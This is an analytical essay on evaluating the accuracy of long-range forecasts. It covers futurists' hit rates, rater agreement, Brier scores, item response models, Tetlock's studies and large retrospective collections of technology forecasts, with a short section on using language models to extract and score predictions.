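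Some forecasters move the date instead. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year. Luu found that by 2016 the date had become 2029. *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) reports the latest version. The date slipped 18 years in the first 15, but only about three in the next ten. The forecast for 2011 remains a miss, and the later ones should be scored separately when they fall due. Similarly, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass famines in the 1970s in his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, and later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

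Kurzweil has been steadier about human-level AI. His books of 1999 and 2005 both predicted it for 2029, according to the publisher's note in his *The Singularity is Nearer*. In September 2026 he still expected it "around" 2029, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*. To Diamandis, the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 makes the forecast look inevitable, but the date has not passed, so it can't be counted in a hit rate yet. Whether it is scored as right will depend on the wording. The bet has detailed rules for the Turing test, but "human-level" could mean passing that test, matching an ordinary adult at most tasks or matching the best experts at everything, and a machine might do these in different years.

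### Right outcome, wrong reason

In 1998, the futurist Patrick Dixon predicted that software would always have bugs, which has been true so far. His reason was that programmers would be too busy rewriting their work for each new generation of computers, but Luu says this causes hardly any bugs. Dixon also predicted that careful people would back up their data online, because a backup would otherwise take thousands of floppy disks. Portable disks with far more room already existed, and people chose online backup because it was convenient. Luu counts predictions like these as correct and gives Dixon an accuracy of 10%, but notes that a strict reader would not count them, because they didn't come true in the way Dixon had said they would.

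The reason an author gives for a prediction shouldn't affect a plain hit rate, which only measures whether events happened, but it matters when someone uses the hit rate to defend a method. One of Kurzweil's few successes on Luu's list is the wide use of cochlear implants by 2019. Their use grew slowly and steadily, as it had before 1999, so the success doesn't support his theory that technological progress accelerates. A scorer can record the event in one column and the author's stated reason in another, leaving the second blank if the author gave none.

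A prediction can also come true by accident. Several of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 concerned remote learning and remote meetings, and Armstrong collected the ratings in spring 2020, when the pandemic had closed schools and sent office workers home. He told the volunteers to judge the predictions against the world as it had been in 2019.

### Choosing the raters

Armstrong first scored ten randomly chosen items from the 2009 predictions by himself, and found five true to some extent, four false and one impossible to classify. The volunteers were a little harsher, and the Youtopia group harsher still. The two volunteer groups differed by 12 percentage points on the same predictions, which gives a rough idea of how much a result can depend on who does the rating.

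People who score their own predictions are tempted to be generous. Luu mentions a futurist who claimed 5 out of 10 and received 0 or 1 from most of the readers who checked. But Steve Yegge, the engineer with the good record, rated his own predictions lower than Luu had. Outside raters can make mistakes too. A reader of Armstrong's results suggested that raters may not know the newest products, while Kurzweil may think such products are more widespread than they are. The reader proposed showing raters Kurzweil's arguments and seeing how many verdicts changed. This would separate ignorance of the facts from disagreement about what the words mean, though a persuasive author might also talk raters into a lenient reading.

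Luu also distrusts Armstrong's volunteers because they came largely from LessWrong and the community around it, and Luu sees no reason to think that an online crowd judges well. Arb Research addressed this problem by checking its raters' work and paying outsiders who found errors, but Armstrong had no such check.

The 34 volunteers in 2020 disagreed moderately. The standard deviation of their ratings for a typical prediction was 0.97 points, compared with 1.4 if they had split evenly across the five answers and 2 if half had said "true" and half "false". They were unanimous on only five predictions, all of which they called false and most of which concerned virtual reality. They disagreed most about whether computing had become so common that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue".

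An evaluator with two raters should also ask how often they would agree by chance. Suppose each calls 80 of 100 predictions wrong, and they give the same verdict on 80. If they had answered at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% anyway. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, compares the agreement above chance with the most there could have been:

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

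A value of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The raters here agreed 80% of the time, which is only a little more than a third of the way from chance to full agreement.

### Combining the ratings

Suppose ten people rate one prediction. Six call it true (1), two weakly false (4) and two false (5). The mean is 2.4, which rounds to 2, or "weakly true". The median, the middle rating, is 1, or "true". A third method adds all ten ratings (six "true", two "weakly false" and two "false") to the totals for all predictions.

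The 2019 figures of 12% "true" and 52% "false" come from pooling the ratings. Luu instead averaged the ratings for each prediction and rounded the result, which left 3 of 105 predictions as "true" and 32 as "false". A prediction rounds to "true" only if its mean is below 1.5. If a share *p* of raters answer 5 ("false") and the rest answer 1 ("true"), the mean is 1 + 4*p*, which is below 1.5 only when *p* is below one eighth. So if four of 30 raters call a prediction false, it cannot score "true", even if the other 26 are certain that it is. The same effect at the other end of the scale reduces "false" from 52% to 30%. Averaging moves disputed predictions towards the middle, so a low share of "true" under this rule partly reflects disagreement among the raters.

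Luu calls the pooled 12% nonsensical because volunteers could skip predictions, so some predictions received more ratings than others. This can distort a total, but it hardly did in 2020. Of the 34 volunteers, 24 rated all 105 predictions and supplied 2,520 of the 3,078 ratings, and leaving out the four who had skipped around did not change the percentages noticeably. The pooled figure is still meaningful as the share of all ratings that were "true", about 12%. It does not mean that 12% of the predictions were true, which is how Luu says Karnofsky read it.

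The objection is stronger for 2013. Luu counts only 506 ratings for the 172 predictions, about three each, and most volunteers rated fewer than half of them. The result hardly changed when Armstrong gave each of the nine volunteers equal weight so that the busiest would not dominate, but many predictions still had only two or three ratings. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later included Kurzweil's book as one of five case studies.

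The 2019 record is poor under any of these rules, and the choice of rule matters mainly to someone who wants to quote a single number. If an evaluator publishes every rating, as Armstrong did, readers can apply the rule they prefer.

### Scoring with language models

This work is slow. Arb's study of three writers took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting texts. In 2025 Jonny Spicer of Sage, an organisation that builds forecasting tools, tested whether language models could do the rest. For *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave OpenAI's models a newspaper article by Isaac Asimov and asked them to extract the predictions about technology and score them on Arb's three-point scale.

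The human readers had found 14 predictions. In the run that Spicer reports, the model found 10 of them (71%) and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as the readers had. Two of the four it missed were a space station and a return to the Moon, which Spicer thinks it merged with similar predictions. The other two were about birth rates, and it probably classed them as not being about technology.

Counting both steps, the model reproduced half of the human result. The sample is also small, so agreement on 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. Across runs on the same article, the older model, GPT-4o, extracted between 6 and 17 predictions, even on settings meant to make its answers repeatable. The newer o1 extracted 12 to 17. An evaluator who used a single run would therefore be calculating accuracy from a total that depended partly on chance.

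Spicer also adjusted the instructions several times to bring the model's scores, which were mostly harsher at first, closer to Arb's. The final agreement therefore shows how well a model can be fitted to Arb's judgements on this article, not how it would do on a new text or whether Arb was right. Luu also thought some of Arb's verdicts were generous, so the model's first scores might have been worth keeping as a second opinion.

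A model's training data also includes much about how things turned out. The model may therefore treat the internet as fulfilling the 1964 forecast of a data facility with wide access, although the forecaster may have meant a single building with a large computer. The same training could affect extraction, if the model picks out sentences that resemble later inventions and passes over the ones that came to nothing. That would bring back the bias towards remembered successes that a complete search is meant to remove. Hindsight affects people too, and the volunteer who found the prediction about local roads trivial wondered whether this was the reason.

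It would help if one model or person extracted the predictions and wrote down what would count as success, and another looked up the facts afterwards. For a prediction due in 2025, the first step could use a model whose training data end in 2023. This isn't possible for old predictions about the year 2000, because all the widely used models were trained on text about that year.

For those, an evaluator can test for the problem by planting false predictions in the text, written in the author's style, and checking whether the model extracts them as often as the real successes. The evaluator can also reverse some predictions, for example by changing "most people will work from home" to "hardly anyone will work from home". If the model finds a way to read both versions as right, it is fitting the words to the outcome, and its scores for that text can't be trusted. Human raters could take the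 same tests.

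## Allowing for difficulty and confidence

Suppose an evaluator carefully samples and scores an author's predictions and finds that half came true. That is an excellent result if informed people at the time would have given each prediction a 5% chance, but a poor one if the author predicted only things like a larger world population. The author's confidence matters too, because someone with a 50% hit rate can be well or badly calibrated.

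Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) shows how hard it is to allow for difficulty and confidence. Kahn had worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation before co-founding the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, in 1961. The book lists 100 technical innovations that the authors call "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports how a panel judged them. Eight experts from industry and universities independently graded each forecast on a five-point scale:

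1. "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that came true
2. "Okay": a good prediction that came true
3. "Not Yet": something that might still happen
4. "Oops": just wrong
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45% were. The best-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts to homes and the use of computers in business. The lowest-rated included human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives.

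The futurist Andy Hines wondered why this was so far below the 67% or so that he and his colleagues had found for their own forecasts. He graded the 100 forecasts himself and got a similar result: 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% were close. So the panel had not been unusually strict. But the gap doesn't show that Hines and his colleagues were better forecasters than Kahn and Wiener, whose forecasts may have been harder.

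### Comparing with a simple method

The simplest baseline is a random guess among fixed answers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, for example, asked experts whether a country's borders would stay the same, expand or contract. A random guesser gets a third of such questions right, so an expert who gets half right has beaten chance. But borders rarely move, so someone who always answered "the same" would do far better than either. This baseline does not work for Kahn and Wiener's list, which has no fixed answers to guess among. Fye et al. and Mullins built random models for dated technology forecasts, but Muehlhauser does not find them convincing.

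An evaluator can compare a forecast of a quantity with an extension of the earlier trend. The 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 was about 0.2 billion too high. In the early 1970s the population was growing by about 75 million people a year. Adding that number every year from 1975 gives 6.0 billion, slightly closer than the forecast. But 75 million was also nearly 2% of the population, and growth at that percentage gives about 6.7 billion, much further off. Because the 1980 forecast looks worse against one trend and better against the other, an evaluator should choose the trend before looking at the outcome, and preferably use one that people were drawing at the time.

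Trends can also help to judge forecasts of inventions, though less exactly. The economist John Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, argues that anyone who extended the trends of 1966 in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, as the Hudson Institute did. He says they would have expected too little only in electronics. Albright's results fit this pattern. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication came true, but Bell Labs' summary of the study gives a rate of 50% or less for each of the other eight fields, which include defence, health and aerospace. If all nine fields had the same number of forecasts, about 41% of those in the other eight would have come true.

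Albright attributes the 80% to trends already visible in 1967, when computing and communication technologies were steadily becoming more capable and cheaper. If so, someone who knew only those trends might have done as well. The figure is evidence that long-range forecasts can succeed where such a trend continues, but weaker evidence that Kahn and Wiener were unusually good forecasters.

A better baseline would be a 1967 poll that asked informed people how likely each of the 100 innovations was. An evaluator could then see whether the book's correct forecasts included innovations that others had doubted. Muehlhauser (2016) says in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that no such poll exists.

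A sceptic who had rejected all 100 forecasts would have been right about 55 of them, but this is a poor substitute for a poll. Most imaginable inventions do not arrive by any given date, so a person who always says no will beat most people who make bold predictions, without knowing anything about technology. Kahn and Wiener's book offers a more useful comparison, because it also lists 25 innovations that they considered less likely and ten that they did not expect by 2000, if ever. If the main list came true more often than the list of 25, and that list more often than the ten, Kahn and Wiener could tell likely innovations from unlikely ones, even if they were too confident about all of them.

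### Rating difficulty afterwards

Without a poll, an evaluator can ask people today to rate how hard each prediction was. But these raters know what happened, and people tend to think past events were more predictable than they were, an error known as hindsight bias. The widespread use of computers in business looks like an easy prediction to anyone who has worked in an office since the 1990s. Human hibernation for months at a time looks like a silly one, partly because nobody has managed it. Raters who make both mistakes give the author too little credit for the hits and too much blame for the misses. Raters can also give too much credit for a hit, if an old description of something like a mobile phone impresses them and they don't know that many other writers of the time expected one.

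Albright's scale includes a difficulty rating of this kind, since the top two grades differ only in how remarkable the prediction seems. This affects the hit rate. If seven of the eight judges grade a forecast "Okay" and one grades it "Oops", the average is (7 × 2 + 4) / 8 = 2.25, and the forecast counts as inaccurate. If two of the seven had been impressed enough to say "Bingo", the average would be exactly 2 and the forecast would count as accurate, although the judges would disagree just as much about whether it had come true. An evaluator should ask separately whether a forecast came true and how remarkable it was.

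Evaluators can reduce hindsight bias by giving raters only material printed before the prediction, such as trade journals and encyclopaedias, and asking them whether specialists already expected the event. Evaluators can also use raters who don't know the outcome, which is possible for obscure technical forecasts but not for something as well known as the spread of computers.

### How sure Kahn and Wiener were

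The book says that, for each of the 100 innovations, one could find a "responsible opinion" that it was very likely to arrive before 2000. The authors add, "We would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates." Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive. If so, they were extremely overconfident. In an older review of calibration research that he cites, untrained people who claimed 90% confidence in their answers to fairly hard general knowledge questions were right 70% to 80% of the time.

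Another natural reading of Kahn and Wiener's sentence is that 90 to 95 of the innovations had a great likelihood of arriving, and "great likelihood" could mean anything from about 65% to 90%. Muehlhauser considers this reading because many of the forecasts are so radical that it's hard to imagine anyone being nearly sure of them.

He rejects it because the authors call their 25 less likely innovations "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". An even-money bet has odds of 1 to 1, so a factor of five either way gives odds from 1:5 to 5:1, or probabilities from about 17% to 83%. If all 100 innovations on the main list were more likely than any of these 25, each must have had a probability above 83%.

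This argument is good but not conclusive. The authors may have meant only that the 25 were less likely as a group, in which case the two lists could overlap in likelihood. They also say that the book does not try to predict "any particular aspect of the future", but Muehlhauser reasonably takes this to refer to its broad "surprise-free" projections, not to a list headed "very likely".

Even on the milder reading, the forecasters were overconfident. If they gave 92 of the innovations a 65% chance and the other eight no chance, they should have expected about 60 to arrive, but about 45 did. Depending on the reading, the error could be anywhere from about 15 percentage points to nearly 50.

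### The Brier score

The Brier score combines confidence and outcome in one number. For each prediction, the evaluator takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

On Muehlhauser's reading, Kahn and Wiener gave each forecast a probability of about 92.5%. Each of the 45% that came true adds (0.925 − 1)² = 0.0056, and each of the 55% that did not adds (0.925 − 0)² = 0.8556. Their score is therefore

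0.45 × 0.0056 + 0.55 × 0.8556 ≈ 0.47

This is much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. The result depends on the confidence the evaluator assigns to them:

| Probability given to all 100 forecasts | Brier score with 45% correct |
|---|---|
| 92.5% | 0.47 |
| 75% | 0.34 |
| 65% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 45% | 0.2475 |

The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that forecasters can minimize their expected score only by stating the probability they really believe. A hit rate is not proper, because it counts a guess made at 51% the same as one made at 99%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* describes a forecaster who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't. This forecaster is always on the right side of 50% but gets a Brier score of 0.24, hardly better than guessing.

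The Brier score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate, and is largest when half the events happen. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated the events that happened from those that did not. For Kahn and Wiener at a uniform 92.5%, calibration error is (0.925 − 0.45)² = 0.226, uncertainty is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, and resolution is zero because every forecast has the same probability. Nearly half of their score of 0.47 comes from overconfidence.

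If they had assigned 80% to forecasts about computers and communication and 41% to all the others, they would have scored about 0.23, again assuming fields of equal size. That is slightly better than the 0.2475 they would have got by knowing only the overall rate in advance. Even perfect knowledge of which fields will do well is little help in predicting which inventions within a field will arrive.

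Good calibration seems easier to achieve than good resolution. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) scored 743 predictions that Open Philanthropy's staff made about their own grants. The predictions had a Brier score of 0.217 and were well calibrated overall, but their resolution was only 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Those made with at least 90% confidence came true only slightly more than half the time, although there were just eight of them.

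### Estimating difficulty and skill together

The Brier score allows for confidence but not for difficulty. Bo and colleagues argue in *An IRT forecasting model* (2017) that a person's average Brier score depends on which events they chose to forecast. A weather forecaster in a desert can score close to zero by saying every day that it won't rain. Open Philanthropy's longer-range predictions were about as accurate as its shorter-range ones, and Prieto suggests this may be because staff avoided long-range questions that looked too hard.

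If several people answer overlapping sets of questions, a statistical model can estimate how hard each question was and how skilled each person is. Such models come from school testing, where the method is called item response theory. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, start from the simplest version, the Rasch model:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *θ* − *δ*

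Here *p* is the probability that a person answers a question correctly, *θ* is the person's ability and *δ* is the question's difficulty. *p* is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and about 73% when ability exceeds difficulty by 1. Merkle and colleagues extended the model to probability forecasts and let a question become easier as its closing date approaches. They applied it to 241 people who had answered nearly all of 133 questions in a tournament run for the US intelligence services.

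ForecastBench, a running test of how well language models predict events, uses a related method. Suppose forecaster A has a Brier score of 0.10 on questions where others average 0.15, and forecaster B scores 0.05 where others average 0.04. B has the better (lower) raw score, but A did better than others on the same questions and B did worse. The method corrects for this, and also for the possibility that the others who answered A's questions were unusually weak forecasters.

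Adjusting for difficulty works less well when few people answer the same questions. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger compared GPT-4.5 with a group of expert human forecasters, although the two had no questions in common. The comparison relied entirely on other models that had answered some questions from each set. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment objects to treating such an extrapolation as a direct comparison. Good Judgment has a stake in this because it employs expert forecasters, but its objection is sound.

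With only one set of answers, these models cannot show whether *The Year 2000* did poorly because its forecasts were hard or because its authors lacked skill. The equation contains only *θ* − *δ*, so adding the same amount to the authors' ability and to the difficulty of every forecast gives the same result.

### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock avoided most of these problems by planning the test in advance. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked experts for probabilities on clearly worded questions with fixed answers, then waited for the outcomes. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, his later book with Dan Gardner, 284 experts made 82,361 predictions. Events that they said had little or no chance of happening occurred about 15% of the time, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not happen.

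People often cite the project as proof that nobody can see more than a few years ahead. Tetlock encouraged this view in a class published by Edge (2015), saying that over five years it is very hard to do appreciably better than a "dart-throwing chimpanzee". The scores that Muehlhauser takes from the 2005 book show a much smaller decline than this suggests. Tetlock calls resolution "discrimination":

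| Forecasts | Calibration (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1–2 years | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Experts, mostly 3–5 years | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Non-experts, 1–2 years | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Non-experts, mostly 3–5 years | 0.020 | 0.021 |

A calibration score of 0.023 means the experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points, and 0.026 means about 16. Their discrimination scores mean they predicted about 16% of the variation in outcomes at the shorter horizon and 13% at the longer one. Non-experts were slightly better calibrated at the longer horizon.

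The small decline is only mildly encouraging, because the experts weren't very accurate to begin with. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that simple rules extending the recent past beat them, and that more sophisticated statistical models beat them easily. Collins also reports Bryan Caplan's complaint that Tetlock was too hard on the experts. Random guessing does get some advantage in such a test, because whoever writes the questions has already removed the implausible answers. The scores provide almost no evidence about how accurate forecasts are over decades.

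### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also asked a few people for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, and the last of these came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chances that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

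The researchers compared them with two simple methods. One always predicted no change. The other always gave the true base rate for the period, which nobody could have known beforehand, so it is a demanding baseline. The table shows Brier scores:

| Topic and horizon | No change | True base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
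| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At 25 years, the nuclear experts' score was half that of the true base rate. On average they gave a 72% chance to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. Specialists in border disputes did no better than non-specialists, and at 25 years both groups beat the true base rate by only about an eighth. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering needed for a bomb follows better-understood principles than the politics of secession.

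The nuclear result shows that some people could forecast some things 25 years ahead, but not how common that skill is. The researchers deliberately chose slow-moving subjects that forecasters had a fair chance of predicting, and only four nuclear specialists took part in 1988 and eleven in 1997. The successes also depend on three events, the nuclear tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea. The Pakistani and North Korean tests count twice because both groups answered questions about them.

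The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. The nuclear specialists put it at 11% and the others at 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if somebody had. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a different rule for rare catastrophes, the logarithmic score, which is −ln(*f*) when the event happens and −ln(1 − *f*) when it does not. If a catastrophe occurs, forecasters who gave it chances of 1% and 0.01% have almost the same Brier scores, 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2.

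The researchers also extended the decline in accuracy beyond 25 years. On their curves, the border forecasts become no better than always saying 50% just after 50 years, while the nuclear experts' forecasts still beat that baseline after a century. The baseline is very easy to beat when events are rare. Always saying 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, while always predicting no change gives a score equal to the base rate, so a forecaster with no foresight can beat the baseline until a quarter of the events have happened.

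## What large collections of technology forecasts show

Researchers have also collected hundreds of old technology forecasts, checked which ones came true, and reported widely different accuracy rates. Karnofsky quotes overall rates of 76% and 37% from two of their papers, though he read only the abstracts, and he warns that the rates are hard to interpret without a sense of how difficult the predictions were. Papers in this field also define success differently, which matters at least as much.

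### The collections

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise helped a little at most, and expertise in the particular subject did not help. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change. This suggests that "no change" is not always the safe forecast, although people rarely predict that something will stay the same unless others expect it to change.

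Much of the later evidence comes from one group of analysts at a US consultancy, the Tauri Group (later Bryce), which began the work for the Department of Defense. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine features of a forecast, including its method, horizon and subject, affected its accuracy. Only method and horizon had a statistically significant effect. This first project covered 310 verified forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Carie Mullins, one of the team, extended it in 2012 by taking 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verifying 1,055.

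Open Philanthropy then commissioned a study of forecasts at least ten years ahead, which also covered population, energy and the economy. Muehlhauser chose 17 documents whose authors seemed to have worked hard, understood how difficult long-range forecasting is and written for a demanding audience, so the sample represents only serious forecasting. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) used 16 of the documents, because the other one only cited other people's forecasts. The 16 contained 761 forecasts clear enough to assess. The analysts were able to check 435 of these, and 152 (35%) had come true on time. For technology alone, 47 of 128 (37%) had.

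The most favourable result comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Kott and Perconti both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, which has an interest in whether such forecasts are useful. They took 81 statements about ground warfare in or around 2020 from five 1990s sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, an Army project and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists each rated the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average rating was 0.76.

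This is the 76% that Karnofsky quotes. The source of his 37% is less clear. It equals Mullins's rate for technology, but Karnofsky calls it an overall rate, and Mullins's overall rate is 35%. It could also be the overall rate in Fye and colleagues' paper. In that case, the rates in the table below imply that only about one in 16 of the paper's forecasts were for more than ten years ahead.

| Study | Sample | Horizon | What counts as success | Result |
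|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Predictions by Americans, 1890–1940 | Outcomes as of 1976 | Fulfilled, or in the process of fulfilment | Under 50% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 technology forecasts | Mostly up to 20 years | Event within 30% of the horizon either side of the predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins, 2012 | 1,055 technology forecasts | Short, medium and long | Event close to the predicted date | Six of eight methods better than a random guess |
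| Mullins, 2018 | 435 forecasts on six subjects | 10 to 36 years | Same 30% rule | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts | 20 to 30 years | Working system somewhere in the world by 2020, with partial credit | 76% average credit |

### Turning statements into dated events

Fye et al. and Mullins treat a forecast as a claim that an event will first happen around a certain year. They count it as correct if the event happens within 30% of the forecast's horizon, which is the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 has a ten-year horizon, so it is correct if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, they used that range instead.

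Mullins also used a dictionary to interpret vague wording consistently. "Soon" means one to five years, and "several" means four to ten. "Likely" and "probably" count as "will", and the analysts leave out forecasts that something "may" happen. A second team could follow these rules and get similar results, which is an advantage over most scoring of individual futurists.

The 30% rule suits a forecast that a new device will appear. It works badly for other kinds of forecast, as Muehlhauser found on checking the results:

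- One forecast from 1975 described the antennas that deep-space stations in California, Spain and Australia would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the analysts marked the forecast wrong by 13 years. But its author was describing what would be there in 1985, not when it would first be there.
- A forecast from 1978 said that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, so the forecast was only 3.3 percentage points too low. The analysts marked it wrong because employment had reached 55% in 1985, and the 30% rule accepted nothing before the middle of 1986.
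- Another forecast said that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. No event could mark the date when this came true, yet many forecasts of this kind received a timing error of zero.

The third kind of mistake can raise the hit rate and the other two lower it, so these examples don't show whether 35% is too high or too low. Such mistakes also appear elsewhere in the data. Mullins removed 12 forecasts as outliers because the event had happened more than 23 years from the predicted date. In five of the 12, the recorded event came before the forecast. For instance, a 1964 forecast that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984 was matched to the bazooka, which dates from 1942. The analysts suspected that they had misunderstood the author in such cases.

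Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, advised against drawing major conclusions from it and suggested that others might judge its forecasts by a different method.

Kott and Perconti's rule doesn't count a forecast as wrong because the technology arrived early. They count a technology as available if, by 2020, someone had built and tested a complete system, put one on sale or used one in the field, even experimentally. If an author in 1991 predicted a weapon for 2020 and it appeared in 2005, they would count a success, whereas the 30% rule would reject anything before 2011. Their rule doesn't require armies to have adopted the technology, because adoption depends on wars and budgets as well as engineering.

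They were stricter than Mullins in one respect. They treated a claim that a technology was possible if research went well as a flat prediction that it would exist, so forecasters lost credit for claims they had made cautiously.

Kott and Perconti's accuracy figure depends on how partial credit is counted. Of the 81 statements, 66 (81%) received at least half credit, and 59 (73%) received more than half. They also report 89%, but that is the share of statements pointing to research that had advanced and was still active, and research can stay active for decades without producing a usable weapon. One source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while another expected no such guns on any aircraft or ground vehicle. At most one of them can be right, so a pooled accuracy rate is a poor guide to how far to trust any one author.

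### What a random guess would score

Mullins wanted a baseline for the 30% rule and calculated how often someone naming dates at random would succeed. The longest horizon in the sample was 36 years, and the largest timing error, once the outliers were gone, was 23 years. Mullins therefore assumed that each event was equally likely to happen in any of 36 + 23 = 59 years. For a forecast with a horizon of *t* years, the years that count as a success number

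1 + 2 × 0.3 × *t*

where the 1 is the predicted year itself. At ten years this gives 7, so a random guess succeeds with probability 7/59, or 12%. Averaged over all horizons from 1 to 36 years, the probability is about 21%. The figure depends heavily on the tolerance: it would be 8% if the rule allowed 10% of the horizon either way, and 33% if it allowed 50%.

Mullins's test doesn't support the reported conclusion that all seven forecasting methods did better than random guessing, which would be right 21% of the time. It checked only whether a method did significantly worse than 21%, and a method can pass without doing better than chance. Forecasts obtained by asking experts came true only 17% of the time (10 of 58). The four other methods with reasonably large samples did beat random guessing, on Mullins's assumptions. The weakest of them, scenarios, got 40 of 128 right, and random guessing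 would get more than 40 right only about 0.2% of the time.

Using a single baseline for every horizon hides something more important. Mullins found that forecasts 10 years ahead came true about as often as forecasts more than 20 years ahead, and concluded that no time frame was more accurate than another. But the 30% rule allows an error of three years in a ten-year forecast and nine years in a thirty-year one. The same formula gives a separate baseline for each group:

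| Horizon | Forecasts that came true | Random guess |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 34% | 13–22% |
| 21–36 years | 37% | 23–38% |

The ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well as random guesses, while the longest ones did at most slightly better than guesses. Longer forecasts were allowed a larger margin of error but had the same hit rate, so accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead.

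The baseline also makes the forecasters look worse than they were, because it assumes that every predicted event happens at some point in the 59 years. Only 236 of the 423 events in the final sample had happened by the time of the study, so someone who named random dates for the same events would have been right about 12% of the time, not 21%.

Tarsney, in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, cites Fye and colleagues' conclusion that "long-term forecasts have a worse success rate than a random guess". If their baseline works like the later one, it takes for granted that the technology will arrive and guesses only the date, whereas the forecasters had to get both right. The 14% hit rate is still poor, but it doesn't show that a person choosing technologies and dates at random would have done better.

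Yes-or-no forecasts are easier to compare with chance. Kott and Perconti mention a 1981 exercise in which forecasters predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen and the other nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the result is modest evidence of skill, from a very small sample in one field.

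### Which patterns recur

Forecasts about computing were more accurate than others in several collections. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy score of 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Sensors scored highest, at 0.95, and weapons aimed at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, and Albright's panel had judged forecasts about computing and communication far more accurate than those in other fields. These groups used different forecasts, judges and definitions of success, so a single scoring rule is unlikely to explain the pattern.

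There is good but less varied evidence that forecasts are more accurate over shorter horizons. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy drops sharply after ten years, and Mullins's 2012 study confirmed this with a larger sample built on the same data and methods. The 2018 study has no forecasts shorter than ten years, so it can't test for that drop, though its results suggest a further decline when the baseline changes with the horizon. Kott and Perconti's scoring rule is much more lenient toward technologies that arrive early, so their 76% accuracy at 20 to 30 years doesn't necessarily contradict this pattern.

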